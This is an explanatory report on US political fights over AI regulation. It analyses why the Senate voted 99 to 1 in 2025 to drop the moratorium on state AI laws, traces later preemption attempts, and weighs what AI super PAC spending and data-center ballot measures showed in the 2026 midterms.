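The focus groups ended on August 20, less than three weeks before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and a later test could find a larger or smaller effect. The August script was persuasive partly because it was news. After Coxon's post, many people in a control group would already have heard a similar message, so the measured effect could shrink even as overall concern rose. Republicans have also heard President Trump call the danger a "hoax" since then. A conservative who was persuaded by the Hugging Face story in August might now hear it as an argument against the president.

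## What moved votes in the fights over preempting state AI laws

Few experiments have measured how legislators vote, so campaigners have to learn from real votes. The best documented is the Senate's 99-to-1 vote on July 1, 2025, to drop the moratorium on state AI laws from President Trump's budget bill. People have since credited the result to concerns about child safety, country music and states' rights, and to Steve Bannon. Each explanation implies a different argument for the next campaign.

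### The House ban and the broadband money

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed a "learning period moratorium" in May 2024, according to Obsolete. A year later Senator Ted Cruz raised the idea at a hearing, and House Republicans wrote a flat ten-year ban on state AI laws into the budget bill, which passed the House by one vote. On June 3 Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene admitted that she had voted for the bill without knowing it contained the ban, and threatened to vote no if the bill came back with the ban still in it. The same day, in a Senate speech titled *AI Civil Rights Act*, Merkley (2025) complained that Republicans had put the ban "nearly 300 pages into this bill".

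A budget bill of this kind needs only a simple majority in the Senate, so Democrats could not filibuster it. But the Senate's Byrd Rule limits such bills to matters that mainly concern the budget. Cruz therefore made the ban a condition for federal money. Under the text his committee released on June 5, states would have to comply with the ban to get a share of $500 million in new funding, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rule, surprised lobbyists on both sides by accepting this version.

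The broadband condition got Cruz past the rule but lost him support. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) reports that the tie to broadband "backfired" because opponents could warn that states might lose $42 billion in existing broadband grants as well as the new money. A revision in late June limited that danger to states that accepted new funds, but the danger was still greatest for rural states, many of which have Republican senators. Montana and New York were due similar sums from the program, but by Obsolete's figures the money equaled 22 percent of Montana's state budget and 0.3 percent of New York's.

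By then four Republican senators openly opposed the provision: Josh Hawley, Rand Paul, Ron Johnson and Tennessee's Marsha Blackburn. The Texas Tribune reported that on June 25 Blackburn sent Majority Leader John Thune a letter against it.

### Counting the attorneys general

Sources differ on how many attorneys general objected, though most of the figures describe a single letter, sent on May 16. Blackburn's *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win* (2025) gives 37, the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Joins Bipartisan Coalition Urging Congress to Oppose Efforts* (2025) gives 39, and the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a release from Senator Maria Cantwell, gives 40.

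The Illinois list of signers explains the difference. It names 39 people besides Illinois's attorney general, for a total of 40. Three of them represent the District of Columbia, American Samoa and the US Virgin Islands, which leaves 37 from states. Six attorneys general sent another letter on June 23, and Fox Rothschild's *Six state attorneys general object to proposed AI enforcement moratorium* (2025) lists them by state. All six had signed in May, so they don't add to the total. The figure of 36 is also cited, but it usually refers to a letter from November 2025.

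### From the deal to the vote

The outcome changed within about 36 hours. Nguyen's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium* covers the last day almost hour by hour.

- **Sunday, June 29.** Blackburn and Cruz announced a compromise. The moratorium would last five years and spare state laws that protect children online or people's names, voices and likenesses. That night the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, published an analysis finding that the exemptions might not work.
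- **Monday morning.** Mike Davis, a conservative activist and lawyer, phoned Bannon at 8 a.m. and asked for the first hour of his program, *War Room*. Davis thought the compromise was worse than the original. Bannon then called Blackburn and told her that his audience would support her if she abandoned it. Meanwhile, advocacy groups sent the legal analysis to Senate leaders.
- **Monday evening.** At about 6 p.m. Bannon announced that Blackburn had changed her mind. She confirmed it at 8, and at 9 she filed an amendment with Cantwell to remove the whole provision. Senator Susan Collins, a moderate Republican from Maine, joined them.
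- **Early Tuesday.** Lobbyists had heard that Trump would endorse the compromise at 1 a.m., but he said nothing. The Senate voted shortly after 4 a.m.

Even on an exempt subject, a state law could survive only if it did not put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Almost any rule for chatbots burdens the companies that run them, so judges would have had to decide case by case how much burden was too much. Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that the Center for Democracy and Technology expected so many lawsuits that they would create a new patchwork of rules.

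Cruz could have tried to write more precise exemptions, but R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, which defended the deal, warned that detailed exemptions encourage more groups to demand their own.

### Why 99 to 1 overstates the agreement

The real division was much closer. If all 47 members of the Democratic caucus opposed the moratorium, Blackburn, Hawley and Paul brought the opposition to 50. An amendment fails on a tie, so Collins supplied the deciding vote.

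A few more Republicans were probably willing to oppose the moratorium. News From The States reported that Ron Johnson and Jerry Moran of Kansas were expected to vote against it, and Lisa Murkowski of Alaska became a cosponsor of Blackburn's amendment, though the Congressional Record (2025) does not show whether she did so before the vote. Counting all three gives 54 votes. The other 45 votes came from Republicans, including Cruz.

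*AI moratorium stripped from BBB*, a LessWrong post, reproduces an explanation from Neil Chilson of the libertarian Abundance Institute, who had promoted the moratorium. He said Republican leaders wanted a 100-to-0 vote to reunite the party after Blackburn's withdrawal threw it into confusion. Chilson had a reason to make his side's defeat look narrow, but other evidence supports him. Cruz told the Senate that many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter", according to *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*. Party leaders also had little room for further quarrels. Inside Privacy notes that the budget bill passed 51 to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie.

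Thom Tillis of North Carolina, the only senator who voted to keep the moratorium, had just announced his retirement and opposed the wider budget bill, so his vote is weak evidence of what he thought about state AI laws.

### Testing the explanations

The compromise gave Republican critics part of what they had asked for. It is a rough test of the explanations because they predict different reactions to it.

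| Explanation | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Child safety | Critics accept a ban that spares children's laws, and leave if the protection looks unreliable | Blackburn did both within a day |
| Artists' rights | The same, with the strongest effect in states with a music industry | Blackburn represents Nashville, but one clause covered artists and children, so her vote cannot separate the two |
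| States' rights | A shorter ban with exemptions is still unacceptable | State officials kept objecting, but several critics were willing to accept preemption by a federal law |
| Hostility to Big Tech | Populists attack any deal the companies might like | *War Room* attacked the compromise all day |
| Avoiding a divisive vote | Supporters switch together once they expect to lose | About 45 Republicans did, including Cruz |

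Child safety and artists' rights best explain the vote of Blackburn, which mattered most. When she left the deal, she said it could let Big Tech "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". But her motives went beyond the deal's text. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* cites a Politico report that she had accepted the deal partly because she thought it would help her Kids Online Safety Act. Neither explanation accounts for the votes of Hawley and Paul, who had never been part of the deal.

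States' rights arguments let governors object without criticizing Trump, but they are a less reliable guide to what senators would accept. After the vote, Blackburn wrote that states should be free to act until Congress passes "federally preemptive legislation" such as her own bills. She objected to removing state protections without replacing them, a much narrower position than opposing preemption.

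The best evidence that hostility to Big Tech moved votes comes from Thierer, who was on the losing side and had no reason to flatter the winners. He called that hostility "the differentiating factor" in Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025). Republican staffers and tech lobbyists gave Nguyen a similar account, with all the credit going to Bannon and Davis. Davis said that 3,000 people had contacted their senators 9,000 times. He also said he had urged Trump and his aides to stay neutral, and Trump's silence left Republican senators without political cover for an unpopular vote.

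But Bannon and Davis had reason to exaggerate their role, and Blackburn's office disputed that Bannon had persuaded her. She heard from him on the same day that advocates were circulating the legal analysis, so the timing doesn't show which one changed her mind. She may well have needed both, because the analysis gave her a respectable reason to withdraw and Bannon's call made withdrawing safer.

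Broadband money is also part of the explanation. Axios (2025) reported that some Republicans disliked the risk to popular internet grants. If money had been their main concern, though, the late-June revision should have calmed them. Instead, the opposition grew that weekend.

Senators' wish to avoid a divisive vote explains very well why the majority against the moratorium was so large, but it hardly explains why the moratorium lost. That wish gave them a reason to join the majority only after others had made the moratorium likely to lose.

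### The small part played by catastrophic risk

Opponents of the moratorium in the Senate fight hardly mentioned the risk of AI killing large numbers of people, according to *AI moratorium stripped from BBB*, whose author worries mainly about such risks. In the House, Greene was an exception, refusing to vote for "the development of skynet and the rise of the machines". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also opposed the moratorium, calling it "far too blunt an instrument" in the New York Times. He objected that states would lose the power to act while the country still had no federal plan. Transformer reported that the White House was annoyed with Anthropic for lobbying against the moratorium.

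People who fear an AI catastrophe still did much of the work against preemption. Transformer wrote that Blackburn might not have changed her mind without Encode, ARI and the Institute for Law & AI. Their most useful contribution that weekend was a close reading of an exemption for state laws protecting children and singers.

Transformer's author also thought the Senate would probably have passed a moratorium limited to laws on extreme risks, such as California's vetoed SB 1047. That can't be tested, but Blackburn's behavior supports it. She had been ready to accept a five-year block on such laws as long as Tennessee's protections for artists and children survived. A safety campaign that relies on allies like her could lose them if a moratorium effectively exempts the laws they care about.

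### Later attempts at preemption

Supporters of preemption tried again within months. They changed the vehicle, the exemptions and eventually the offer.

| Attempt | Offer to critics | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, summer 2025 | At first nothing, then exemptions for children and artists | Senate removed it |
| Annual defense bill, late 2025 | No settled federal standard | Congress left it out |
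| Executive order, December 2025 | Child-safety laws exempt from its proposed legislation | In effect, but it does not itself cancel state laws |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Light national rules | Congress has not enacted it |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Federal audits, safety plans and incident reports for frontier developers | Sponsors reduced the preemption in July |

The defense bill was a harder test for Republicans because Trump publicly asked Congress to block state laws. UnHerd (2025) described opponents ranging from progressive Democrats to Bannon, Hawley and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida. Thirty-six attorneys general wrote to congressional leaders on November 25, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025). JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state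 AI regulation* (2025) reports that they warned about scams, inappropriate conversations with children and chatbots that feed delusions.

Cohen Seglias' *Latest Developments in Efforts by State Attorneys General to Preserve Local Authority* counts 22 Democrats, 11 Republicans and three independents from US territories among the letter's signers. That makes 33 states, down from 37 in May. A few Republicans may have declined to sign because of Trump's request, but far fewer than one might expect from a party so loyal to him.

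After the defense bill, Trump turned to his executive order, which needed no votes in Congress. Opponents could no longer win by persuading four senators and had to defend state laws in court. Trump also exempted child-safety laws from the legislation he wanted drafted, which protected part of what Blackburn had bargained for. The March framework then returned the question to Congress, where preemption again needed votes.

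The Great American AI Act was different because Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan offered real federal rules in exchange for three years of preemption. Bullock thought that most of the AI safety community would support the bill or stay neutral if it clearly displaced only the state laws on catastrophic risk. Some child-safety advocates might do the same. But the draft covered any state law "specifically regulating" how companies develop AI models. That phrase was new to preemption law, and Bullock expected courts to apply it to more than the laws on catastrophic risk.

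ARI and its allies campaigned against the clause in Trahan's home state of Massachusetts, where they collected thousands of petitions. They also promoted a letter to Congress from more than 200 state lawmakers in 42 states. Michael Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Louis Blessing, an Ohio Republican, led the letter, according to MacKenzie's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress*. In the passage MacKenzie quotes, the lawmakers warn that states could lose laws on copyright, child abuse images, discrimination and privacy, and say the bill had no federal framework to replace state protections. That complaint was fair for those four subjects but misleading for frontier safety, where the draft went beyond existing state law.

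Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the preemption clause in the FRONTIER Act without a vote on the original version, so nobody knows whether the letter and petitions mattered more than the district polls or criticism from experts like Bullock. By December 2026, the three leading frontier bills, including Trahan's revised version, would all leave stronger state laws in force.

### Blocking a bill and passing one

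Opponents of the moratorium won with a coalition too small to pass an ordinary bill. The 51 senators who had committed by Monday night were enough to amend a budget bill. To end debate on their own AI bill, they would have needed nine more senators, all Republicans, and a text that Blackburn, Paul and Cantwell could all support.

After the moratorium's defeat, LessWrong users debated whether the same tactics could work for both blocking and passing bills. The post's author argued that opponents of a bad bill can honestly raise every objection to it, including ones they care little about, but supporters of a good bill have to explain what it is really for. A commenter disagreed, saying the defeat suggested that a campaign should add things its allies want, build a giant coalition and use whatever arguments work.

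The preemption fights can't settle that disagreement, because none of them ended with Congress passing an AI safety law. They do show that provisions meant to win over allies have to hold up under legal scrutiny, since Cruz lost Blackburn's support over exemptions he had written to please her. Blackburn has found it harder to pass a bill than to block one. Fifteen months after 99 senators voted for her amendment, Cruz alone held up her NO FAKES Act.

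## What the 2026 midterm elections showed about AI messages

The midterms of November 3, 2026 gave campaigners evidence from real voters, but it is hard to interpret. Three networks of political groups spent tens of millions of dollars fighting over AI policy, yet many of their ads never mentioned AI. Democrats also did so well that almost any message they used looks successful.

### The three networks

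Leading the Future, the network backed by OpenAI's president, wants a single national framework for AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found that the network passes most of its money to two other super PACs: Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans.

Public First, its main rival, wants stronger safeguards and has the same structure. By late October its nonprofit had given $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which supports Democrats, and $7.9 million to Defending Our Values PAC, which supports Republicans. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the nonprofit $40 million on the condition that none of it be spent on elections. The restriction may matter less than it seems, since a gift that covers a group's educational work frees other donations for campaigns.

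The third network, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, tries to make AI money a liability for candidates who benefit from it. In October, Tomorrow Together entered Senate races with $2.5 million in advertisements against Republicans Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas (Gold, 2026, *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*).

### Advertisements without AI

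Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future funded both an advertisement praising Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, because he "fought back against MAGA" and another calling Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, a "MAGA warrior". Public First's two arms similarly appeared supportive or critical of Trump depending on the audience. The groups' names don't help voters either, as The Texas Tribune (2026) pointed out. "Defending Our Values", for example, doesn't mention AI.

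The AI message in this kind of campaign is meant for politicians. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, as saying that the spending was partly "a signal to other politicians". Legislators learn that sponsoring an AI bill may bring money or an attack, while voters see advertisements about Trump. A candidate's win with such advertisements is very weak evidence that voters liked an argument for AI safety, because they may never have heard one.

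### The Bores primary

The two large networks mostly avoided each other's races during the primaries. The exception was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan, where RAISE Act sponsor Alex Bores ran. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reports that Leading the Future supported the final law but opposed Bores, largely because he had pushed for a stronger version.

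Even in this race, the advertisements turned to other subjects. Think Big attacked Bores because his former employer, Palantir, worked for the immigration agency ICE. Bores said he had quit over that work, and NBC News noted that one of Palantir's founders had supported Leading the Future. Jobs and Democracy PAC replied with the corporate-power argument, saying that "right-wing billionaires" were trying to buy the seat, rather than with a warning about dangerous models.

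Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who won with 39 percent. Lasher had been the favorite, with the endorsement of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and $10 million in support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. He had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act and backed a moratorium on data centers, so voters who chose him over Bores were hardly rejecting AI regulation. In his victory speech, he told both AI companies that he wouldn't be "taking my cues from either of you" on protecting children, jobs and the environment. His list covered three of the most popular frames but not extinction.

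Leading the Future's attacks on Bores may have helped him. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before the attacks and finished within a few thousand votes of winning (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). But safety groups also spent about $19 million supporting Bores, so nobody can tell how much of his rise came from backlash to the attacks. In remarks that Encode has republished, Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser who was about to join OpenAI, thought one could argue that Leading the Future should have backed Bores because Lasher might prove worse for the industry.

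Doug Fiefia's win in his Utah state senate race in the same primaries was more encouraging for Republicans who favor AI rules. He won after criticizing AI super PACs. The White House had earlier pressed him to drop a transparency bill.

### What candidates chose to say

The Tech Oversight Project, the advocacy group that had commissioned polls in two sponsors' districts, counted 136 races (100 for the House, 17 for the Senate and 19 for governor) with advertisements about "tech accountability" between July 1 and October 30 in its report *The AI Election* (2026). Democratic campaigns used the message in 125 of these races and Republican campaigns in 28, so both parties used it in 17.

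The group wants Democrats to run against Big Tech, and its method may exaggerate the gap between the parties. When it searched online advertisements, it prioritized candidates and groups such as End Citizens United and the League of Conservation Voters, which mostly support Democrats. Its count of races is probably too low, because the researchers could not monitor streaming television or every local station.

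A bigger problem for AI safety campaigns is that the group counted an advertisement blaming a data center for someone's electricity bill the same as a warning about AI's dangers. Its listed search terms include "data center", "big tech", "surveillance" and "kids online", but not "artificial intelligence". Some candidates did warn about AI's dangers, but the most common themes were living costs and corruption.

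Tech Oversight's best argument is that campaigns usually test a message before they spend heavily on it. If more than 100 campaigns chose this message, many probably had private evidence that it worked. But they may also have copied one another. And a message can work for a Democratic candidate without making any Republican legislator more willing to support a bill.

### Why the spending totals differ

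Published totals for the election range from $29 million in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) to $250 million in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) and Kate Gage's guide to the AI factions each give a figure in between.

| Total | Given by | What it covers |
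|---|---|---|
| Over $29 million | Rouhandeh | Direct spending on candidates by pro-AI groups only, before the election |
| $72.3 million | Gage | AI-focused super PACs on all sides, as of November 6 |
| $79 million | Stan | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate races |
| $250 million | White | Cryptocurrency and AI super PACs together |

The last two figures are closer than they appear, because White attributes about $170 million to the cryptocurrency industry, which leaves roughly $80 million for AI.

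Leading the Future had paid out about $52 million by late October, but $40 million of that was transfers to Think Big and American Mission. Adding those transfers to the two groups' own spending would count the same money twice. Nonprofits can keep much of their spending private, so every total in the table is probably too low.

Groups that favor safety rules or attack AI money outspent the industry's side by $44.4 million to $27.9 million, according to Gage's figures. Leading the Future had raised far more than it spent, and it became cautious after the primaries. Less than a week before the election, Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

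### Results by network and party

Overall win rates are weak evidence about AI messages, because these groups prefer to back candidates who are already expected to win. By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future backed had won their primaries. The general-election races that Gage singles out are more informative.

| Network | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Backed by Leading the Future | Jared Moskowitz won in Florida | Darline Graham, Aaron Flint and Laurie Buckhout lost |
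| Backed by Public First | Manny Rutinel, Brian Poindexter, Bob Brooks and Scott Wiener won | Carlos De La Cruz, Rhett Marques, Scott Singer and Alex Mealer lost; Senator Pete Ricketts won |
| Attacked by Guardrails Alliance or Tomorrow Together | Jimmy Gomez lost | All nine targets lost |

Party affiliation explains the results in the first two rows better than AI policy does. Democrats won and Republicans mostly lost, whichever network supported them. In one Florida race, the industry network Leading the Future supported the Democrat, Moskowitz, who beat Singer, the candidate Public First supported.

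The attacking groups have the best record, which Gage gives as 11 wins in 11 attempts. But both groups targeted Husted, so they had only ten targets between them, and nine were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. Husted's race also suggests that the attacks decided little. The cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million to keep his opponent, Sherrod Brown, out of the Senate, and Brown won anyway. Tomorrow Together spent only part of its $2.5 million on the race, which is unlikely to have changed the result.

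Gomez is the one target whose defeat the Democratic wave can't explain, because he was a Democrat. His loss to a democratic socialist fits the theory that AI money hurts a candidate on the left, but voters may also simply have preferred a more left-wing candidate.

In South Carolina's Senate race, super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won the seat in a very conservative state. This race looks like the best evidence that the message worked, and the nickname may well have helped. But Democrats also won in other places where Republicans usually win, so it is unclear whether Andrews would have won without it.

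### The votes on data centers

Local ballot measures are a cleaner test because voters decided on data centers directly. The side opposing the industry won 40 of the 41 measures, which were spread across ten states. Almost 20 were in Ohio, and the industry's only victory came in Harwood, North Dakota. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter, while Perry, Ohio, set financial and operating conditions for large data-center companies that want tax breaks, according to Merchant (2026) in *A generative election*.

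Such measures tend to reach the ballot where residents are already angry, so the 40 of 41 result overstates opposition to data centers in the rest of the country. Still, CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which large majorities opposed building data centers in their own communities. These voters are potential allies for an AI safety campaign, but their opposition to local data centers doesn't show what they think about testing frontier models.

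### Did AI decide votes?

In NBC's exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. But the Republican polling firm Cygnal found that AI drove the choice of only 1 percent of voters, the lowest figure for any option. Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan, presented that finding at a discussion covered in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026).

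The two numbers can both be right, because a voter can call several issues major factors but name only one as the main issue, and most name something other than AI. NBC's question combined AI with data centers, so some of the 56 percent may have been thinking only of their electricity bills. That makes the question a poor measure of concern about catastrophic risk. Cygnal's figure can understate AI's influence, because an issue can affect many votes without being anyone's first concern.

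Other pre-election evidence is closer to Cygnal's answer. A Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people found that AI had gained more importance than any other issue but still ranked 29th of 39. However, the survey predates the summer's AI incidents. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) judged in July that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

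Some writers give the issue more credit. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) makes the claim in its title, and PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had taken hard lines on data centers. An exit poll commissioned by Climate Power, which had an interest in the result, gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on the issue among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). The backlash probably helped Democrats at the margin, but they had so many other advantages that it is impossible to say which seats it won them, if any.

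Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, thought voters felt that the world was "spinning faster" and slipping out of their control, and were not angry about any one thing AI had done. Almost any of the frames could appeal to that feeling, so it is useful in a campaign but gives little guidance about which law to pass. Cygnal's respondents did include AI companies, along with health insurers and drug companies, among the industries Democrats should crack down on.

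### What legislators concluded

Democrats appear to have concluded that confronting the industry is safe and probably popular. On election night Brown told supporters, "I do not work for data centers", one of several such lines collected in *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech* (Hendrix, 2026). Within a month, Democrats had introduced or revised three frontier AI bills. But the speeches and the bills address rather different problems. New members who campaigned on electricity prices still need someone to explain why they should care about model testing, though Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047, does not.

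Republicans' conclusions are less clear. Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah helped announce the strongest of those bills 16 days after the election, so the defeat did not deter every Republican. But Public First had in effect promised election help to Republicans who supported safeguards, and most of those it helped lost. Ricketts won, but almost $13.5 million in cryptocurrency money was also spent against his opponent. An advertisement accused him of supporting tax giveaways to Meta, so support from a safety group did not protect him from the corporate-power message.

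By late October, groups skeptical of AI had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and under $1 million attacking Democrats, according to Rouhandeh. A Republican senator could reasonably read those figures as evidence that AI safety is becoming a Democratic cause, or as a warning to move away from the AI industry before the next election.

The Senate also lost Susan Collins of Maine, a Republican who had been willing to cross party lines and helped remove the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. She was defeated despite $810,000 in support from the Alliance for a Better Future. Her Democratic successor may vote as she would have on AI, but advocates still need four Republicans to end a filibuster. The industry is also still seeking support from those Republicans. Leading the Future finished the election with more than $20 million unspent and said that 2028 would "show who actually cares".
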